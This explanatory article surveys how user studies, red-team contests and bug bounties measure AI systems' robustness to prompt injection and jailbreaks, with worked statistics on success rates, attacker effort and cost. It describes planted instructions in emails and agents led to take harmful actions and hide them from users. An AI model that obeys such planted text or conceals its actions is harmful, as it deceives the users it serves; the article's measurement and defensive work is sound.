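# User studies as a measure of the real-world adversarial robustness of AI systems

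## What robustness benchmarks measure and where people come in

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Most published figures come from benchmarks, in which a program sends a collection of attacks to a system and counts how many work. User studies measure something different by observing people as they attack a system, use one while someone else attacks it, or try, without special skill, to get dangerous help from one.

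An office worker might use an email program with an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, writes a summary each morning, and can draft and send replies. One day a message arrives that looks like an ordinary invoice. It also contains, in text the worker cannot see, an instruction for the assistant to put an urgent item about a change in the supplier's bank details in the summary.

This is a *prompt injection*, meaning instructions that a third party plants in material an AI system reads. It can work because a language model processes its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, without reliably separating them. Criminals already use the method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that combined a lure for the recipient with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. The security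 firm Barracuda, which analysed the campaign, also described a tampered invoice much like this one, but did not say how widespread the campaign was.

In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker. For example, a user might find a wording that gets the same assistant to write a batch of fraudulent emails, which its developer has forbidden. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction, but it uses "prompt injection" more broadly and calls planted injections "indirect". NIST adds that planted injections often harm the user. Unlike a jailbreak, then, an injection may have to get past a person as well as a model, at least where somebody reads what the assistant produces.

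Developers answer both with *safeguards*, which are measures to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning abusive accounts. Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on the *threat model*, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) divides the threat model into the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. In the invoice case, the attacker is an outsider who wants a payment, can send mail to the worker, and never sees the assistant's summary. A safeguard that is good enough against this outsider may no longer be good enough if they get a private copy of the assistant to practice on.

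### What goes into a score

A *static benchmark* runs the same fixed set of test attacks against every system. A current example is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The team sent 264 plain prompts, covering eleven hazards such as violent crime and breaches of privacy, to eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download). They then sent versions reworked with known jailbreak techniques. Automated judges, which the team calibrated against human raters, decided whether each reply violated a written standard. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% on the reworked ones.

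The benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two conditions, which the team calls the resilience gap:

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

NVR is the share of replies that do not violate the standard, so the average gap is 88.92% − 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models lost about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues are not sure why. Those three models may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The judges also make mistakes, usually by marking safe replies as unsafe.

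Such a score measures only how often a given set of attacks succeeded on a given version of a model. Every attack in this benchmark is a single text message from the user to a model without tools. An excellent score for one of the eight models would therefore have no direct bearing on how an email assistant built on that model handles the invoice.

Testers usually report results as an *attack success rate* (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASR should be treated as an estimate rather than a fixed property of the system, much as a survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate of how future patients will fare. The quantity being estimated is well defined only once the tester has specified what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue and in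 what proportions, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A human or automated judge then decides whether each attack meets the success criterion, often imperfectly. If one jailbreak scores 65% and another 40%, the first is the better attack only if both figures estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, the comparison is like comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another.

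The unit that counts as an attempt can change the figure several times over. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If the tries were independent and equally likely to work, a rate of only 6.7% per try would be enough to produce that, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. A tester could truthfully report the same system at 7% or at 50%. (Real tries are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures.)

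An attack's success rate also depends on which stage counts as success. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) labels five points in an attack on an email assistant: the assistant retrieves the message, the injection gets past the defences, the assistant calls a tool, it fills in the tool's details as the attacker wanted, and the attack as a whole succeeds. Of a hundred planted messages, the assistant might retrieve eighty, act on ten and complete the fraudulent action in three. The success rate could reasonably be reported as ten per cent, counting every message acted on, as three per cent, counting only completed actions, or as three in eighty, counting completed actions among the messages retrieved.

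A fixed attack set also doesn't change in response to the system being tested. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises according to how a particular system or defence behaves, and it can succeed where every stored attack fails. A well-known example involves image classifiers. The standard attacks of the time followed the *gradient*, the calculated direction in which small changes to an input most increase the model's error. Some defences had only garbled the gradient, so the standard attacks failed and the models looked robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) presented attacks designed to work around the garbling, and these got past seven of the nine defences it examined from a single leading conference.

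That history is a reason to be cautious about reported improvements. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time. But attackers could still have an even chance of succeeding within ten tries, and that figure is more useful than the decline to someone defending an inbox.

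### What the score leaves out

Even an ASR with its attempts, stages and judge fully stated would leave four things unknown.

Robustness benchmarks don't measure who would attack a system. The tester supplies the attacks, so the score doesn't show whether anyone outside the laboratory sends such messages, how many they send, or to whom.

Another question is how long attackers would persist. A fraudster might give up on the invoice after two failures or send a new version every day for a month. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck". It also notes that evaluations measure a model at one moment, and that the results may change when somebody invents a new attack.

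A third question is whether the user would notice that something is wrong. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that an attack on a model succeeds only if a person acts on the wrong output. They expect people to accept AI suggestions unchecked in low-risk work such as sorting email and to check more carefully when mistakes would be serious, but to skip those checks under time pressure. A few obvious errors may make users stop using the assistant, which would also defeat the attack. These expectations are based on simulations and earlier research into how people rely on AI. There is little direct evidence from people under attack. Of 9,275 papers on adversarial inputs, Fan and colleagues found 9 that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They probably missed some, because software did most of the screening by comparing abstracts with set descriptions, but even 90 would be only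 about 1% of the papers.

The fourth question is whether a successful attack leads to harm. A false line in the morning summary does no harm until someone pays the wrong account, which may never happen at a firm that phones suppliers to confirm changes to their account details. The harm from a jailbreak depends on whether the forbidden text lets the user do something they could not have done without it, which a judge cannot determine by grading the reply.

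### Why practitioners doubted laboratory attacks

Complaints of this sort predate chatbots. In 2013 researchers described inputs that looked almost identical to normal ones but made a neural network give the wrong answer. Thousands of papers followed, and most of them, according to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), called a network robust if it still classified a certain percentage of altered test inputs correctly. This work largely failed to persuade the people who ran spam filters and fraud detectors.

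Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals have easier options than finding a gradient, which takes either a copy of the model or, usually, a great many queries to it. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The great majority of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that the security field had known for decades.

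The effort and money an attack takes were central to the argument, but researchers had been measuring them badly, mostly by counting queries to the model. In a 2021 contest to slip phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their own expertise. The winning attack may not have taken fewer working hours, but nobody recorded them. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that four top security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, and found that three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

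The argument was never conclusive, because an incident database misses attacks that no victim detected. The team ended its conference talk by admitting, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all six kinds of attack they asked about were possible in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had more access than they really would. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides a strong counterexample. The researchers used gradients to fool the component that routes Gmail attachments to the right malware scanner, and changing 13 bytes of a file was enough in 90% of cases. Google had published the component, so they could practise on an exact copy. Google has since deployed a hardened version. The researchers were working with Gmail's permission, so the case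 proves that the attack was feasible but not that a criminal would have attempted it.

Some of the scepticism remains. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) states that a decade of robustness research has yet to show significant practical impact, and elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, still defend the sceptical view for one kind of security software. The main premise of that view no longer holds for language models, because an attacker needs no gradient to write a persuasive paragraph. At a 2022 seminar that helped prompt the gradients paper, people from industry kept remarking that "Real attackers guess". Guessing in plain English is a good way to attack an email assistant, and study participants can do it as well as anyone.

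### The people in a user study

Participants who attack a system to find its weaknesses are called *red teamers*, and they range from hired professionals to entrants in open competitions. If they have a test copy of the email assistant and a way to send it messages, they will adapt their attacks without being programmed to. They can supply the missing data on persistence: how many tries and hours a success takes, what people change after a failure, and when they give up. They are poor evidence of who would attack, because the researcher chose them and often pays them.

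Other participants play the user under attack. They work through an inbox with the assistant's help while the researcher plants a message in it. The study records whether they notice anything wrong and what they do next, so it covers the half of the attack that Fan and colleagues found missing from the literature. It also gives some evidence about harm, because a participant's approval of the changed bank details would cost a real firm money.

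Researchers can assess the harm from jailbreaks by studying novices who try to misuse a system. They assign a task that stands in for the dangerous one and compare what people accomplish with and without the AI system. The difference is called *uplift*. If beginners can write equally convincing fraudulent emails with a search engine and a template, a jailbroken email assistant provides little uplift, even if its attack success rate is high.

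None of these people can show who attacks real systems, or how often. That has to come from records of real use, such as a provider's logs, abuse reports and messages that security firms intercept. These records contain only what somebody caught, and they can lack a denominator. Barracuda's emails prove that somebody is sending prompt injections to working inboxes, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many messages were sent, or how many assistants and people they fooled.

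## Choosing what the study should measure

A firm that asks whether its email assistant is robust is usually trying to make a decision, such as which of two suppliers to choose, whether to let the assistant send replies without approval, or whether a stricter filter would disrupt too much ordinary work. No single measure is enough for all of these decisions. Researchers have to choose their measures before the study starts so that they record the right data. They can't calculate what share of attackers succeeded without knowing who made each attempt, or how many hours a successful attack took without tracking time.

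| Measure | How to calculate it | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts | Comparing two systems or defences under the same attacks |
| Attackers who ever succeed | People with at least one success ÷ all people who tried | Choosing between limits on attempts and checks on who gets an account |
| Scenarios broken | Scenarios in which anyone succeeded ÷ all scenarios tested | Finding what to fix or switch off before release |
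| Effort to the first break | Working hours or money until an attacker succeeds | Judging whether the attacker in the threat model could afford to succeed |
| Cost to legitimate users | Ordinary sessions blocked or made worse ÷ all ordinary sessions | Deciding whether a stricter defence is worth having |

### Attempts and attackers

The success rate per attempt is the easiest of these measures to collect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, uses it to report how well safeguards hold when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. In the chemical tests Gray Swan reported in November 2026, the chance that a single attempt would break the safeguards was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are good for comparing models, but predicting what happens when many people attack one model also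 requires an assumption about how the successes are spread among the attackers.

Suppose that 0.5% of attempts on the email assistant succeed. If every attempt has the same chance and the attempts are independent, then someone who makes 1,000 of them will almost certainly get through at least once:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Suppose instead that 5% of attackers succeed on 10% of their attempts and the rest never succeed. The average success rate is still 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, but at most 5% of attackers will ever succeed, no matter how many times they all try.

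The two cases call for different defences. If the firm cuts each attacker off after 20 attempts, the share who succeed falls from 99% to about 10% in the first case. In the second case it falls only from 5% to 4.4%, because the skilled few rarely need more than 20 attempts. Checking who gets access would work better against them.

A short study could easily fail to distinguish the two cases. With ten attempts per participant, 4.9% of participants would succeed at least once in the first case and 3.3% in the second, a difference too small to detect reliably without thousands of participants. With a hundred attempts each, the shares would be 39% and 5%. Measuring the share of attackers who succeed therefore requires letting participants make many attempts and recording a participant number with each one.

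A low share of successful attackers is also less reassuring when attacks are easy to copy. If one of the skilled 5% posts a working message on a forum, the other 95% can paste it. When a jailbreak can spread this way, the firm needs to know how long it takes for anyone to find it.

The share of scenarios broken also depends on effort. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts at each scenario would break about 39% of them and a thousand would break nearly all, so the results of two studies are comparable only if participants worked equally hard on each scenario. The measure is most useful when the study lists which scenarios were broken. An assistant might resist every attempt to make it change payment details yet forward confidential messages to anyone who asks in the right way. The average success rate of the attacks could look tolerable, but a firm that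 saw the list would switch off forwarding.

### Hours to the first break

A firm may have to assume that a skilled and patient attacker will eventually make the assistant fail, and measure how much work that takes. This is difficult because some participants never succeed.

Suppose ten red teamers have eight hours each to break an assistant. Three succeed, after one, three and six hours. Two give up, one after two hours and one after four, and the other five are still trying when their time runs out. The three successes took 3 hours 20 minutes on average, but that would be a poor estimate of how long it takes to break the assistant, since most participants worked longer than that without succeeding.

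Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who leave a trial early or are still alive when it ends. They treat these patients as *censored* observations: the event had not happened by a known time, and what would have happened later is unknown. The usual way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of S(t), the probability of surviving beyond time t:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product runs over the times up to t at which somebody succeeded, nᵢ is the number of people still working just before each of those times, and dᵢ is the number who succeeded then. People who give up count in nᵢ until they stop. In the example, ten people were working at the first break, eight at the second and six at the third, so the assistant's estimated chance of surviving eight hours of attack is 9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6, or 66%. The median time to a break is more than eight hours, but we can't tell from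 the study how much more.

This estimate assumes that the people who gave up were as likely to succeed as those who carried on, which may well be false, since people tend to stop when they run out of ideas. If neither of the two who gave up would ever have succeeded, the share of red teamers who can break the assistant within eight hours is 30%, not 34%. If both were about to succeed, it is 50%. Asking people why they stopped helps to narrow that range. In a larger study, a curve that drops early and then stays flat suggests a few capable attackers among many who would never get through.

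The best-known figures for expert effort come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. Red teamers searched each system for a *universal jailbreak*, one method that works across many forbidden requests, in this case requests about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes of expert time on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

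The increase is impressive, but it comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and gave other comparisons where the differences were nearly as large. A single model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different providers, some took 30 minutes and others five hours. A buyer who cares about fraudulent email would learn little from the biological figure. A model's general ability isn't much of a guide either, since the institute found almost no correlation (R² = 0.097) between models' scores on a standard capability test and their resistance to attacks from a public competition.

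Expert time also depends on which tools the experts have and which attacks they already know. The ten-minute attack exploited a publicly known weakness, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it, while the seven-hour attack was new. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A red teamer using it might spend far fewer hours breaking a system even if its safeguards hadn't changed. A study that reports hours should therefore also report the participants' tools and the attacks they knew beforehand.

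One later data point comes from the trade publication CybersecAsia, which reports that in 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours of testing. "Within hours" is too vague to extend the trend, but it doesn't suggest another 40-fold rise.

### The price of a jailbreak

Money is a more natural unit than hours when a program does most of the attacking. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ranked the safeguards of four leading models using this unit. For the ranking, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red teamer built another 500 by choosing combinations that tend to work.

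The team tested these attacks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on half of those, they ran it on the full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

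| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found at random | Expected cost of finding a first one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206, but over $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581, but over $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |
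| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |

The two cost columns answer different questions. The average is simply what the team spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of those found may be minor variations on a single idea. For the last column, Timm and colleagues therefore modelled an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, screens each cheaply, tests the promising ones thoroughly and stops at the first that passes:

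cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate

FAR.AI's team also raised the cost estimate where the successful attacks were near-duplicates. The estimate depends heavily on the method used. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a simple average of $24. The modelled attacker would expect to spend $206, or $954 without the cheap screening. The models' ranking stayed the same under all the assumptions the team tried, so it is more reliable than the dollar figures.

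"Over $14,200" is a censored observation, because the search ended without finding a universal jailbreak. When none of n randomly chosen candidates works, the share that work could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, one candidate in 333 might still work. The team used an upper limit of this kind to calculate the minimum an attacker should expect to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. A longer unsuccessful search would have raised the figure without any change in the models, and the figure can't be used to rank the two unbroken models.

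The prices cover the API fees for sending requests to the model. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude the labour of building it. The announcement therefore describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology, which contradicts the announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on that model in every domain. The counts are probably too low. When the team checked its automated judges against human labels on 600 responses, the judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures.

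For anyone planning a user study, the most interesting result is how much better one expert did than random selection. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert was choosing from a fixed set of techniques, and none of the attacks adapted to a model's replies. That may be why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which the UK institute reportedly broke within hours, though the two teams may also have faced different versions of its safeguards. A high price on the leaderboard is good evidence of robustness against an attacker who reuses known techniques, but much weaker evidence of robustness against a specialist who adapts to the system's responses.

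### Legitimate users

An assistant that refused every message would be perfectly robust by all the measures described so far. To measure how much less useful refusals make an assistant, a study also needs data on people who aren't attacking it.

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, set out a way to do this, which they call D-SEC, short for Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model. It treats attackers and legitimate users as two separate populations. The unit in both is the session, a run of messages and replies in which people can learn from each reply before they send the next message. An attacker's session ends either in an exploit or in failure. A user's session counts as completed if the defence blocks nothing in it. This gives two rates:

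- attacker failure rate (AFR) = attacker sessions without an exploit ÷ all attacker sessions
- session completion rate (SCR) = user sessions without a block ÷ all user sessions

When every session is a single message, AFR is one minus the attack success rate. A third measure, attacks per exploit, captures how many attempts a successful attacker needs. The developer then looks for the defence with the highest value of

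V = (1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to usefulness.

Suppose a strict filter on the email assistant has an AFR of 98% and an SCR of 80%, while a lenient one has 90% and 97%. The strict filter scores higher whenever λ is below 0.32. The developer has to choose λ, and because AFR and SCR are both rates, neither reflects how rare attackers are. If one session in a thousand is hostile, then in 100,000 sessions the strict filter stops 8 more attacks and interrupts about 17,000 more ordinary sessions. The strict filter is worth using only if a successful attack does more than 2,000 times as much damage as an interruption, which might be true for a firm that could lose a large payment to a fake invoice.

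Pfister and colleagues tested the method with Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. Each level has a different defence, and the team assigned some of these defences in random order. Over about five weeks in 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions. Players prove success by entering the password, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. Of the players who attempted the hardest level, 2.9% to 6.4% beat it, depending on the version of the game. Everyone who attempted it had already beaten the earlier levels, so an unselected group would presumably have done worse.

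The data on legitimate users were much more limited, but they showed two ways a study can go wrong. One is to test with unrepresentative requests. The team compared 1,000 general chatbot prompts with 60 harmless prompts it had written to look suspicious, and for most defences the completion rate differed greatly between the two sets. An accounts department's requests about bank details probably look more like the second set, so a study of the email assistant should use requests from the people who will work with it.

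A defense can also make an assistant less useful without blocking any requests. Adding security instructions to the model's system prompt shortened its answers to harmless prompts and changed their content, even when the model didn't refuse. SCR would not detect these changes. A user study can detect their effects by measuring whether people finish their work, how long they take and whether they stop using the assistant.

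Measuring whole sessions also lets a study assess defences that a test of single messages could not. In one simulation, the team ended a session after three flagged messages, which stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past the ordinary defences. Fewer user sessions were completed, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the team had to build the longer user sessions by stringing together unrelated prompts. Real users who are blocked often rephrase the same request and may be blocked again, so the real drop could be larger.

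Benchmark makers have also started to measure usefulness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Anyone building such an index has to decide how much weight to give refusals relative to answers, which is the same choice as setting λ. A firm with its own view of that trade-off will want to see the two results separately.

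### What the attacker gets

A model can comply with a forbidden request and still be of little help. It may give a vague answer, get the facts wrong or answer an easier question, and a novice may not notice. FAR.AI's judges checked whether a response was relevant and actionable and contained enough of the expected harmful content, but not whether it was correct. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

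The jailbreak can also make the answer worse. Many attacks disguise the request or bury it in a long story, so the model has to work through the disguise as well as the problem. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the *jailbreak tax*. If it were large and consistent, a developer could argue that even a successful attacker would get only a much weaker model.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested that argument at Anthropic on the company's own models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly in biology, and compared the scores with the same models' scores without a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at maximum length. Stronger models lost less partly because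 they could decode disguised questions that weaker models could not.

The result is more worrying for defenders because the UK institute's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%, and it evaded Anthropic's filters on 92–100% of a small set of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the model. The loss also didn't grow as the attack got better at evading the filters, so a more determined attacker wouldn't lose more performance.

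The tax remains for some kinds of work. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate what an attacker loses on a long project. However, these averages include many clumsy attacks that a capable attacker would avoid. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe, which seems right for the strongest models.

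A study can handle this by scoring each successful attack twice, once for compliance and once for correctness. Ideally, it would use harmless questions of similar difficulty so that the correct answers are known. Whether a person could use a correct answer is a question of uplift.

Successful attacks also differ in severity, but D-SEC in its basic form counts every exploit as equally severe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a finer scale, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens to the standard severity scores for software flaws. The scale rates a jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy. Anthropic has published an early draft of its own severity framework. On a scale like the Forum's, ten participants who each get one mildly improper sentence out of the email assistant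 would matter less than one who finds a message that anybody can paste in to make it repeatedly write convincing scam emails.

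## Recruiting people to attack the system

A firm that wants to test how well its email assistant resists human attackers can run an open competition, offer a bounty for each reported weakness, or hire specialists. These approaches attract different people and reward them for different things, so the same assistant could look much weaker in one study than in another.

### Open competitions

Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI systems for prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest that offered $40,000 and attracted 464 participants, from beginners to experienced red teamers. Not counting duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

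Each of the contest's 41 scenarios put the participant in much the same position as the fraudster with the invoice. A user gives an AI agent (a model that can act through tools) a harmless task, and the agent reads something that an outsider could have written. The participant writes that text. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant's message has to make the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In others, the agent writes code or operates a computer through its screen.

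In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the concealment test in only about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% success rate. The 16% figure is more relevant to a firm whose staff rarely read the assistant's replies.

The success rate also depended on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks. The overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and Dziemian and colleagues used attempts as the denominator. They counted identical text sent repeatedly to the same model in the same scenario as one attack, but counted an attack with one character changed as new.

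The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of false ones, so nobody could pick a target by its reputation or easily tell others which model was weak. This also eases the concern that the competition favoured Anthropic, which proposed it and made the model that did best. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers didn't have consistently higher attack success rates.

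Participants could still break a model with a low rate in many scenarios. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Participants also had advantages over a real attacker. They could read the whole conversation before writing anything, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and watched how it responded. The organisers also asked providers that normally add separate filters to turn them off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, and warn against reading them as real-world attack frequencies. "Upper bound" is fair given how much information participants had, but someone with the same information and more skill or patience could do better than the average entrant.

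### A few people do most of the work

The 50 most active of the 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts and about the same share of the successful ones. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the other 414. The test was therefore much narrower than one would expect from the number of participants.

Individuals had even more influence on the attacks that worked most widely. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in several scenarios. A single participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, the contest might have missed its most useful finding. Three of the other four families also came from one person each.

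This concentration makes the results less precise than they appear. For the scenarios in which agents used tools such as email and shopping, the reported success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow is appropriate only if every attempt is independent, but one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

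design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person. The average participant made 585 attempts. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be 6.8, and the confidence interval should be about 2.6 (the square root of 6.8) times as wide. The formula assumes that everyone made the same number of attempts. Because they did not, the true correction would be larger.

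A firm analysing its own competition can calculate the interval without the formula by resampling participants instead of attempts. It should also recalculate the main results without the most active participant. If removing that person's attacks changes the ranking of two suppliers, the results don't show which is more robust.

### A larger contest with different units

An earlier Gray Swan contest was several times larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes totalling $171,800. They broke every model in every type of task. Indirect attacks (planted injections) succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat.

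The difference between the 27.1% in 2025 and the 2026 results, none of which was above 8.5%, doesn't show that agents became much more robust, because the 2025 rates are shares of user sessions, and a session could contain many attempts. The 2025 contest produced a little over 62,000 successes, or about 3.4% of attempts, which is close to the 3.2% of 2026. This similarity doesn't prove that robustness stayed the same, because the 2025 total includes direct attacks and the two contests used different models, scenarios and success criteria.

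The gap between direct and indirect attacks is more informative, because both rates come from the same contest and use the same unit. It also holds for each kind of harm that participants attempted both ways. They got agents to take forbidden actions in 36.8% of sessions with indirect attacks and 4.2% with direct ones. Participants chose their own method, so the people and scenarios behind the two figures may differ, but that is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap by itself. The gap is a reason to spend more of the email assistant's testing budget on incoming messages than on what employees type.

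### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays for each report that meets a stated standard. It is suited to finding something rare, such as a universal jailbreak, for which an average success rate would be uninformative.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) recruited people to attack a safeguard at Anthropic. The safeguard consists of two filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One checks the user's messages, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears. Participants got ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had to find one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions their method got the model to answer.

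About 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and Anthropic invited 405. It chose most of them by using a language model to score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Those invited included academics, professional bounty hunters and newcomers. About 183 became active, which the team defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the safeguard was built. After a submission, participants learned which answers had passed and could try once more.

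The bounty had no time sheets, so Sharma and colleagues inferred the hours from usage logs. They divided time into intervals of equal length and counted a person as working throughout any interval in which they sent at least one query:

total hours = length of interval × number of active intervals, summed over participants

The result depends on the interval length. Queries sent at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:20 count as ten minutes of work with five-minute intervals, and as thirty with half-hour intervals. The team surveyed participants during the programme and chose the length that best reproduced the hours reported by 69 of them. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. People may overstate their hours, which would make the estimate too high. A firm could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking participants to start and stop a timer.

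Nobody found a universal jailbreak. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much of the expected detail as answers from a model without safeguards, and none of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six. When the team required as much detail as in the unguarded model's answers, no report passed on more than five.

None of the 183 active participants succeeded, but by the 3/n rule, as many as about one person in 60 could still be able to find such a jailbreak with similar effort. One report appeared to show a success, but the team traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifiers, but a firm deciding whether to release a product should count it, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any component.

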